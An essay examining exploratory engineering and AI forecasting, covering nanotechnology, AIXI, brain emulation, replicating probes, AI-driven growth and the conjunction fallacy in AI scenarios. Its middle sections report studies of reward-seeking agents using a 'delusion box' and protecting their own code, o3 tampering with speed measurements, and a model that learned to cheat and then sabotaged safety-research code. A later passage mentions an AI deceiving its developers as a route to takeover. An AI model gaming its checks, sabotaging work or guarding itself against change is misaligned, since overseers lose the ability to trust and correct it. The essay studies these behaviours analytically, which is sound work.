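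Rintamaki doubts that the mechanical computer described in Drexler's *Nanosystems* would replace electronic ones. In Drexler's design, tiny rods slide to represent ones and zeros, and each switching operation would take about 0.1 nanoseconds and use less than 10^-21 joules. By Rintamaki's rough figures, electronic switches now use about a thousand times more energy but are about a hundred times faster. Newly discovered forms of friction would also reduce the rods' energy advantage.

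Drexler's rule was to choose parts that are easy to analyse, so he avoided electronic devices of that size, which involve quantum effects that are hard to model. Manufacturers are unlikely to choose the design in the book, because they can test a device that is hard to model and use it if it works better.

Time adds to the cost. An investor who wants a return of 7% a year must get back about $15 for every dollar tied up for forty years. A government might accept a lower return, but it would still have to choose this project over others that pay off sooner. A chip company can earn money from each small improvement, but the developers of a molecular factory may have nothing to sell until it is finished.

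### Failing to refute a design

Freitas and Merkle argue that the burden of proof favours them, because one feasible design is enough to show that a molecular assembler is possible, while a critic who calls it impossible has to rule out every design. They are right, and Smalley's two objections did not come close to doing that. But the same standard requires supporters to produce a complete design that works. Calculations with important parts missing do not meet that standard, so the claim can remain unproven even if critics fail to refute it.

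Drexler wrote in 2003 that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but Moriarty thought that he and Jones were among the few physicists who had read the book. Even careful readers might miss a flaw that appears only when someone builds the machine, such as an unexpected form of friction. Rintamaki similarly argues that computer models can show that a design will fail, but that only an experiment can show that it will succeed.

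Supporters also cite Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites as historical evidence, but they chose these examples knowing that both ideas had worked. The success rate would be 67% if only one other person had done equally careful work and been wrong, and 5% if 38 others had. Nobody has counted such failures, and it would be hard to do so because a design that no one has built might be unsound, or sound but too expensive, and the historical record often doesn't show which.

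The examples on the other side have the same defect. Freitas and Merkle compare their critics to William Leahy, the American admiral who insisted in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. Smalley had once said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, and Drexler quoted this back to him. But people remember the experts who wrongly denied that something could work and forget the many who correctly turned away inventors of perpetual-motion machines.

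Optimistic predictions of when molecular manufacturing would arrive have done badly. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first molecular assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. The first hand-operated mechanical replicator, a set of blocks, dated from 1957, and the first automatic one, a Lego robot, from 2002. They added the same 45-year gap to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had assembled living amoebas by hand from the parts of others. At about the same time, according to Jones, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said that a fabricator within a decade was "plausible". Jones called that highly implausible, and he was right. None of these dates followed from the physics in *Nanosystems*.

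Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, the fact that nobody has built a molecular factory is only weak evidence that one is impossible. Suppose someone was initially 80% confident that one was possible, and thought that if it was, there was a 50% chance that someone would have built it by now. Their confidence should now be about 67%. If they had put that chance at only 10%, because so few people were trying, their confidence should fall only to 78%. If a well-funded laboratory repeatedly failed to build even a small diamond structure, that would justify a much larger drop, but no laboratory has yet tried on the necessary scale.

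## Can the powers and behaviour of superintelligence be worked out in advance?

One of Hanson's readers suggested that advanced AI could shorten the wait for molecular factories. Superintelligent machines would have to be capable of the research and actually do it rather than something else. People study capability and behaviour with different methods. A mathematician can analyse how an agent would treat its reward without knowing whether the agent controls a factory. Engineers don't need to know who will run a power system to calculate how fast it could grow.

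### AIXI and the delusion box

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) applied Drexler's approach to behaviour. They pointed out that testing and formal verification, the usual ways of making AI safe, work only on systems that already exist, and proposed using the mathematical structure of whole classes of future agents to predict how they would behave. They admitted that this stretched Drexler's definition, because the agents they studied might never lead to a useful design.

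They started with AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that don't fit. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^−*L*, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then works out how much reward each course of action would bring under each program, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

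No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore relied on finite versions, and said the results did not depend on unlimited computing power. A rough approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave agents of this type a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects from doing its job honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Ignoring it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

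*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists. If it yields 0.9, the agent has to be 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach whatever certainty it needs.

They reached the same conclusion about an agent that seeks a fixed goal and judges success by its observations. They also reached it about an agent that tries to predict its observations, because that agent can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge would mostly leave the box alone, since it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself.

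Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box lets it get the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to protect the code. Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them had rigorous proofs.

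### Two proposed remedies

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed changing what the agent values. The agent infers a model of the world from its history, then calculates utility from the state of that model instead of from its observations. Hibbard's example is his concern for his dogs, which he could not see or hear but believed were resting in the kitchen. Someone with that concern would not be satisfied by a picture of happy dogs that they knew was fake. Similarly, an agent that valued the state of the world would gain nothing by deluding itself.

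The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, so the description may match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing. Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples but gave no general proof. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that any error in the learned model becomes an error in the utility function.

Daniel Dewey proposed "value learners", which start out unsure what they should value and treat experience as evidence about it. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. The value of an action is

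Σ P(history | action) × Σ P(utility function | history) × utility of that history

where the first sum covers all possible histories and the second covers all candidate utility functions. A message from the owner saying "I'm at home" would give more weight to the functions that favour delivery there. But the drone might also score well by getting the owner to send whichever message is easiest to satisfy, unless its rule for weighing evidence discounts messages that it caused. The designers have to write that rule, so the remedy moves the problem from specifying what people want to specifying what counts as evidence of it.

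### Do these results apply to trained neural networks?

AIXI calculates its expected reward before every action. When developers train a neural network, they instead use reward to determine how to adjust the network's internal numbers, and the finished network may never receive a reward again. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a network trained this way need not seek reward at all. If he is right, Ring and Orseau's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to such a network.

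The formal work has still helped researchers decide what to test. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau (2017), turned several such problems into small computer games. Each game has a reward the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, the agent is meant to sail around a track but can collect the same reward by moving back and forth over a single square. Neither of the two learning systems they tried handled the games satisfactorily.

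Large language models have since done similar things in realistic work. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with how the speed was measured. On a larger set of other tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. This fits the inequality in one respect, since an agent has to know about a shortcut before it can use it. But o3 didn't cheat in most of its attempts at the first set, whereas an ideal reward-seeker would have taken a safe shortcut every time it saw one.

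Ring and Orseau's argument explains only part of what happened in an Anthropic experiment published in November 2025. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, including by sabotaging code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The argument explains why cheating would earn reward, but both versions of the model earned reward that way, so it doesn't explain why the change of wording affected their other behaviour so much. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct.

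A developer can therefore use a theorem about ideal agents to decide which failures to look for, but not to predict how often a particular network will fail or what else will go wrong when it does.

### Starting from the human brain

Another approach is to assume an artificial mind that behaves in ways people already know. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered copying a human brain into a computer. A machine would scan a preserved brain in thin slices, software would turn the images into a model of the cells and their connections, and a computer would run the model. Engineers would need to know how each type of part works, but not how the parts together produce thought.

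The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed depend mostly on how detailed the model must be. Modelling only when each neuron fires would take about 10^18 operations a second. Including the electrical activity within each neuron raises the figure to about 10^22, and including the cell's chemistry as well raises it to about 10^25. The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest, and only experiments can show which is right. In 2024 scientists published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what the cells do.

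Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers have succeeded in emulating human brains and asks what kind of society would follow. He calls the emulations "ems" and applies ordinary economics and psychology to them because he regards them as people. Suppose a copy of a lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and earns $100. Anyone can make money by running another copy, so the number of lawyers grows until pay falls close to $2. Since employers would copy the most productive workers, Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people. He thinks that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain and that the economy might double every month or so.

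*The Age of Em* needs several assumptions beyond the one it is often said to rest on. Emulation has to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, the copied minds can't be improved very much, and governments have to allow strong competition, since a limit on copying would keep wages up. The order of arrival already looks wrong, because developers have made far more progress with trained networks than with emulation. Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on that order, since it applies to any worker that someone can copy cheaply. His accounts of how ems would make friends or choose leaders depend on human psychology, so they don't apply to trained networks.

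### AI as services

Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), given the year before his long report of the same name, begins with the AI industry instead. AI comes from research and development, which consists of many fairly narrow tasks. As companies automate these one at a time, AI technology improves faster and faster, without any one system having to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks early theorists pictured advanced AI as a single agent with goals because people were the only intelligent systems they knew.

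Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, which eventually cover every task, including developing new services. His example of superintelligence without agency is a translator with complete knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives. It turns one string of characters into another and has no plans of its own. He expects people to build agents too, such as self-driving cars, but as products with limited tasks. He thinks leaders would ask AI for options on large decisions and choose among them, because they wouldn't want to give up their power.

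An audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with competence at everything would be more useful. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, because he could not see what single objective would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. He was largely wrong about this, since developers have done something close to it by training large networks to predict the next word in text from every field. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest he was right that AI would speed up AI research task by task.

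In his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler, now at RAND Europe, argues that people expect machines to want to survive because every intelligence they have known evolved, and organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Trained systems have no such history. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the will to survive comes with intelligence, but it doesn't answer Ring and Orseau, whose agent protects its code only because it needs the code to keep collecting reward. Whether that danger is real depends on whether developers build systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, and customers may well pay for them.

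### Epoch AI's three steps

Forecasts of what superintelligence could build are often very bold. Cotra has written that a large population of superhuman AIs might develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. In July 2026 Epoch AI objected that people had thought hard about how capable AIs might become but had rarely worked out how difficult such technologies are. It proposed a procedure with three steps:

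1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what robots they control. Each might, for instance, match a human remote worker and need one Nvidia H100 chip.
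3. Estimate how long these workers would take, or what resources they would need.

An analyst can then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes. Economists already study how AI might affect growth, but a GDP figure doesn't show whether anyone could upload a brain or build a new weapon. Epoch AI found plenty of exploratory engineering that left out the second step, but only one public example that included it.

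### Replicating probes

The example of the self-copying probe comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which argues that the lack of any sign of aliens is more puzzling than it looks because spreading between galaxies would be easy. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform.

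"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun to power the launch of probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself. In the version with fusion rockets, a probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down on arrival, and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies, which takes about 1.4 × 10^30 joules in total. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The collectors capture a third of this, and the launch system delivers half of that to the probes, leaving 6.3 × 10^25 watts. At that power, the launches take about 21,600 seconds, which is the six hours of the title.

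The time required depends heavily on the weight of the copying device. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly because an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, builds a large solar-powered structure. An earlier and much more detailed design by Freitas weighed 500 tonnes, 17 million times as much. Using that weight raises the time from six hours to 11,400 years.

The estimate for Mercury depends on different inputs. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the energy they collect to throw material into space. By the paper's figures, one square kilometre of collectors could launch enough material in a year to build about 140 more, but each new one takes five years to come into service. The collecting area grows exponentially, and the machines finish dismantling the planet in 31 years. In a simplified calculation with the same figures, cutting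 the energy available for launching by nine-tenths lengthens the job by only about 60%, while halving the five-year delay shortens it by more than 40%.

Exponential growth can make a mistake matter less, but it can also make one harder to notice. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, points out that the plan ignores waste heat. If all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If lifting the planet's material produces as much heat as useful work, keeping the surface at 4,000 kelvin would extend the disassembly to more than fifty years. Keeping it at 2,000 kelvin, roughly where Mercury's rock and iron melt, would extend it to about 850 years.

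Sandberg now prefers much lighter collectors, for which the largest asteroids would supply enough material. That may avoid the problem, since machines scattered across many small bodies can shed heat more easily. A delay of even ten thousand years hardly matters for the original question about aliens, because galaxies are billions of years old, but it matters a great deal if someone cites the paper to show what AI could do within decades.

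### A solar economy that copies itself

Epoch AI found only one example, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that factories otherwise use today's methods. He uses official statistics on what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how quickly the whole stock of machines and buildings could reproduce itself. He finds that the economy could double in about a year, or in about two if people consumed a moderate share of the output. Reaching that pace would take several years, because the present economy makes too few capital goods.

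*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) examines whether better technology could speed up growth further. Binder concentrates on energy, because a solar panel must produce as much energy as its manufacture used before it has supplied enough to make another. The proposed panel is a thin plastic film that workers or robots roll out on the ground and staple down. It lasts one year instead of twenty-five, which is long enough if the whole system doubles every few weeks.

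With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, each watt of average output takes 0.9 megajoules to build. One watt supplies 0.9 megajoules in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the construction energy goes into cables, converters and pylons, and about a sixth into the panels. The system would take 28 days to supply the energy used to build it if the power had to travel 3,000 kilometres, and about four days if people used the power on the spot.

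Those figures leave out the factories. In a slowly growing economy, a smelter's cost is spread over decades of output, but in a fast one most smelters are new and have produced little. Binder's formula for the maximum growth rate *g* per day is

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

The first term is the energy going directly into the power system, and the second is the energy going into the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Other versions of the design take between 9 and 23 days to double.

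Some of the parts are unproven. The solar cells are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Materials could also run short quickly. Binder calculates that known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and reaching 100 from there would take two and a half doublings, or 40 days at full speed. He thinks designers could do without caesium and get iodine from seawater.

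The result also covers only one industry. It limits how fast an economy that uses this power system can grow, and any other industry could lower that limit. Binder says robots and computer chips might do so, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from first principles. Readers of the first part thought advanced chips were the most likely obstacle. Binder doubted this but had not examined them separately. Someone who reposted his interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concluded that Binder had shown such an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

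### Reasoning from human-level AI to superintelligence

Both calculations describe technology that human engineers can already picture, and a superintelligence might find something better. Epoch AI answers with a lower-bound argument that doesn't require knowing how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones could too.

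The argument is sound if everything else stays the same. But a smarter AI may need far more computing power, so there might be a million of them instead of a billion. The argument also depends on their behaviour, because they must be willing to do the work. And it gives only a lower bound, so a superintelligence might still succeed where a billion human-level AIs failed.

For a related reason, the bound may be far too low. Nielsen (2024) observes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it doesn't require a superhuman mind. The same is true of routes to useful inventions. Analysts can only base their calculations on designs they already have, so they will tend to miss whatever is most distinctive about superintelligence.

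The premise about human-level AIs also needs support, which a large number of workers doesn't provide. Nielsen notes that science depends on facts that people have to observe, some of them over long periods. Suppose a project would take human researchers eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. AIs that think a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in a month, but the project would still take more than two years. AIs that think a thousand times faster than humans would save less than another month.

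More workers help if they can run experiments in parallel, and smarter workers may need fewer experiments. Neither helps much when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. If a molecular factory required 500 rounds of building and testing, and each round took a day, the work would take at least 500 days, however much the workers thought between rounds. A superintelligence might need only 50 rounds, but nobody knows how to estimate how many it would need.

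Physical work adds further delays. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects rapid industrial growth to start later and go more slowly than rapid AI improvement, with AI at first directing human workers. Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. But somebody still has to build the first robots, and until there are enough of them, the pace depends on human workers and existing factories.

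## Does detail make a scenario informative or only persuasive?

Physics may limit how fast a robot economy could grow, but we can't use it to predict who would build the first robots or how a rival government would respond. Scenario writers fill these gaps with details, such as a stolen model, a president's name or a treaty. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, because one more thing has to happen, but people often find the longer story easier to believe.

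The chances of a scenario's steps multiply, as they do for a machine with many uncertain parts. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 35% chance. At 80% per step, the chance falls to about 11%. For the whole story to be more likely than not, the ten steps have to average more than 93%.

A low probability isn't a fault in itself. The claim that AI will matter in the 2030s is almost certain but gives a minister nothing to act on, whereas the claim that China will steal a leading American model in February 2027 would be very useful if there were good reason to believe it. The danger is that detail can make people more confident in a claim without giving them any evidence for it.

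### Experiments on detailed stories

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most of their respondents thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and argued that people had judged how well each description fitted Linda, not how likely it was.

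People make the same mistake with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, whose share of greens was closer to the die's.

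Two other experiments used events much like those in scenarios. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their estimates averaged 2.2%. The others considered a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and their estimates averaged 3.1%. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered similar questions. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47%.

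Causal links seem to be especially persuasive. When students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% chose the second as more likely. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was someone else, picked at random. Scenarios consist largely of causal links like the one between age and heart attacks.

Merely imagining an event can also make people think it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but did not affect their predictions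 of the team's record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference to their answers.

The simulation heuristic is the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily one can picture it. It may affect even serious judgements. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports experiments in which mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

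### Is it really a fallacy?

Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, and most of the later argument has been about what it means. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that several such biases disappear when the questions ask about frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, with some sympathy for both sides. Tversky and Kahneman had found part of this effect themselves. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. A scenario writer could use the same technique by asking, "Out of 100 futures that begin like the present, in how many do the two governments sign a treaty?"

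*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire and colleagues, 2018) argues that people learn from the information in a question, which they cannot do from the roll of a die. This matters for the Istanbul result because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland might have learned of a realistic way for a diplomatic break to happen, and 0.47% might then have been a better estimate than 0.14%. The two averages contradict each other, but the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no help in judging estimates below 1%.

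### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, tested whether writing scenarios would improve them. The economist Bryan Caplan recounts for Econlib (2006) that consultants sold scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock had experts work through possible futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy. In one Canadian scenario, Quebec seceded, the Atlantic provinces stayed close to Ontario, and Alberta considered closer ties with the United States.

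Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Each outcome had become easier to believe, but the experts had not lowered their estimates of the others to compensate. They also gave higher probabilities to events that never happened.

"Foxes" who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors. Tetlock uses the term for open-minded people who draw on many ideas, and in most of his other tests they were the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the stories, so their forecasts suffered less.

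Probabilities that total 158% must be wrong. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 brings the total to 100% and lowers a 40% estimate to about 25%, but it still leaves too much weight on a vivid outcome if that estimate rose more than the others. The finding about events that never happened is weaker evidence against scenarios. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made experts take a break-up more seriously would hurt their scores. The same exercise might have improved the scores of experts on the Soviet Union in 1988.

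People can be too confident that things will stay as they are, and imagining alternatives may correct this. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who held strong theories and preferred settled explanations tended to deny that history could easily have gone differently. Many surprised themselves when encouraged to explore particular what-ifs. But the more effort experts put into imagining alternatives, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

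### Yudkowsky's two warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the conjunction fallacy to futurism in *Burdensome Details*, a 2007 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He advises readers to "feel every added detail as a burden", even one extra roll of the dice. He recalls meeting someone who was captivated by the details in a futurist's predictions. When he explained the Polish experiment, the person asked what it had to do with the futurist.

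A month later, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that novels and films can't be serious attempts at forecasting because a storyteller cannot write "I don't know". To show why, he wrote a parody in which the hero boarding an alien spacecraft has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar and a 45% chance of carrying a black discus.

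Yudkowsky thinks film-goers treat *The Terminator* as a historical case, much as if its nuclear war had happened on another planet, and ask whether history will repeat itself. He doesn't accuse them of believing that the film will come true. He caught himself treating a Vernor Vinge novel the same way. Someone had cited a character with a computer linked to his brain as evidence that such links don't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

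His other objection is that a story makes people skip most of the reasoning needed to support a prediction. He calls a future like that in *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit halves the probability, so the starting odds are about 1 in 2^100. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds would be 1 to 4, and seven more bits would make them 32 to 1. So it takes nearly all the evidence just to make the idea worth considering. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true is treating the idea as worth considering without having any of that evidence.

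*AI 2027* tries to choose the most likely next event, while a film's screenwriter chooses an exciting one. But it still has to follow a single sequence of events, and anyone who asks only whether the future will resemble *AI 2027* also overlooks the other possible sequences.

### What multiplying the steps leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one, and got an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver could have seen beforehand that the chances should rise from stage to stage, because a candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that should help in the fourth. If the chances had risen from 50% at the first stage to 60%,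 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the later ones, the overall chance would have been 14%. Yudkowsky later called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

Many outcomes can also come about in several ways. Suppose three independent routes lead to the same outcome, each with five steps that have an 80% chance apiece. Any one route has a 33% chance of being completed, but there is a 70% chance that at least one will be. Critics therefore cannot show that an AI takeover is improbable just by showing that one story of it is. The 70% figure depends on the routes being independent. If all three need an AI that can deceive its developers for a year, and there is only a 30% chance of such an AI, the chance that any of them is completed cannot exceed 30%.

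Tversky and Kahneman saw that scenarios can mislead people about plans. A plan succeeds through a chain of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways, so scenarios make success look more probable than failure even when the two are equally probable. The treaty in *AI 2040* has to last about ten years. If it could collapse in five independent ways, each with a 3% chance every year, it would have only a 22% chance of surviving, even though a story about any one of those collapses would not be very convincing.

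Scenario writers can also reply that they never expected their exact story to come true, and that what matters is the probability of the whole family of similar paths it represents. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, also called *Burdensome Details*, supports this defence with the principle that a forecaster can add up the probabilities of all the ways a detail could turn out if the forecast makes no claim about it. Suppose a story has three essential steps with a 70% chance each and ten incidental details with a 50% chance each. The exact story has about a 0.03% chance, while the family has a 34% chance. *AI 2027* names the winner of the 2028 election, but its main argument does not depend on who wins.

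This is a good defence if the writer says in advance which details are incidental. Otherwise the writer can later widen the family to include whatever happens. Lifland's defence, that the real future will also be full of unlikely details, is weaker, because it doesn't make the particular details in a scenario any more likely.

### Figures and appendices

Numbers can be persuasive details too. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing advanced chips. The figure looks like a measurement, but nobody has carried out such an inspection. If inspectors found only 95%, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large, and a secret project could advance faster. Because the story uses a single figure, readers cannot tell from it how much the ending depends on the estimate.

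Critics of AI scenarios say that mathematical appendices make a story seem more precise than it is. The charge is fair when a wide range in the appendix becomes a single number in the story, or when a graph doesn't come from the model it appears to illustrate, as titotal found with *AI 2027*. But titotal could find this mismatch only because the authors had published their code. Removing the appendix would leave the story just as precise and much harder to check. It would be more useful to put the range beside the number in the story and say how the story would change at either end.

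### Three remedies

The AI Futures Project acknowledges most of these problems. It notes that writing "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward, and accepts that a story doesn't show which details are essential or which ones its writers are sure of. It used footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements to address this. It also warns that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over, and recommends outside reviewers to help with that.

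Marking the important details helps careful readers, but journalists and politicians may never read the footnotes. Writers can at least check their own markings by changing one detail at a time. If *AI 2027* had a different president with the same advisers, the plot could stay almost the same. If China never stole the model, the race would be less close, and OpenBrain would have less reason to take risks. The theft therefore needs much better evidence than the election result.

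Another remedy is to publish probabilities separately. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) described a proposal to combine scenario planning with numerical forecasts, so that policymakers could consider surprising futures and still decide which to prepare for first. RAND and Metaculus have since turned this into a procedure, summarised in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners write scenarios, identify the forces behind them and look for early signs of each. They turn those signs into questions with definite answers, keep the most useful ones, and revise the scenarios as the forecasts change.

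For a scenario about an AI treaty, forecasters might estimate the chance that the United States and China will begin formal talks on chip inspections by the end of 2027. That is much easier to judge than the whole scenario. But the early signs that are easiest to check may be weak evidence about the most important steps, such as whether researchers can control a superintelligence. RAND and Metaculus also describe the method as exploratory and have yet to show that it leads to better decisions.

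The AI Futures Project recommends writing rival scenarios, which should stop one vivid story from dominating. But Tetlock's exercise shows that people given several vivid stories may overestimate the probability of each. A later experiment suggests that instruction can reduce that risk. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to imagine more futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%.

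Over the tournament's first year, people with scenario training forecast better than those with none. People with probability training, who had learned to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did better still. The gains were modest. Among forecasters working alone, average Brier scores in the first week of a question were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In a question's last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams, at 0.24 against 0.22.

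The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and many concerned events with plenty of precedents, such as whether a prime minister would leave office. There are no past cases that show how often superintelligence leads to a treaty. Writers of rival AI scenarios can still make their probabilities add up to 100% and reserve a share for futures they haven't imagined. If they rate three scenarios at 50%, 30% and 15%, they leave only 5% for everything else, which is very little for a technology that nobody has built.

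## How well past dates and scenarios have matched events

Assigning a 5% probability to futures nobody has imagined requires a guess about how often such futures occur, and past forecasts offer some evidence. Dated predictions are the easiest to check if they define the outcome clearly, as with a prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A scenario also gives an order of events, which can be right even when every date is wrong. If the order is right, a grader can measure the pace by comparing the time needed to reach a given point in the scenario with the time it took in reality.

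Comparing forecasts with events can give reason to trust one forecaster more than another, but it cannot show that a probability distribution was right. Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%. If it arrives by then, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by four to one. If it does not, they should favour the second by three to two.

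Scoring many predictions from one source helps less than it seems to, because they tend to go wrong together. If AI improves faster than expected, it usually does so on most tests at once. When the errors of *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

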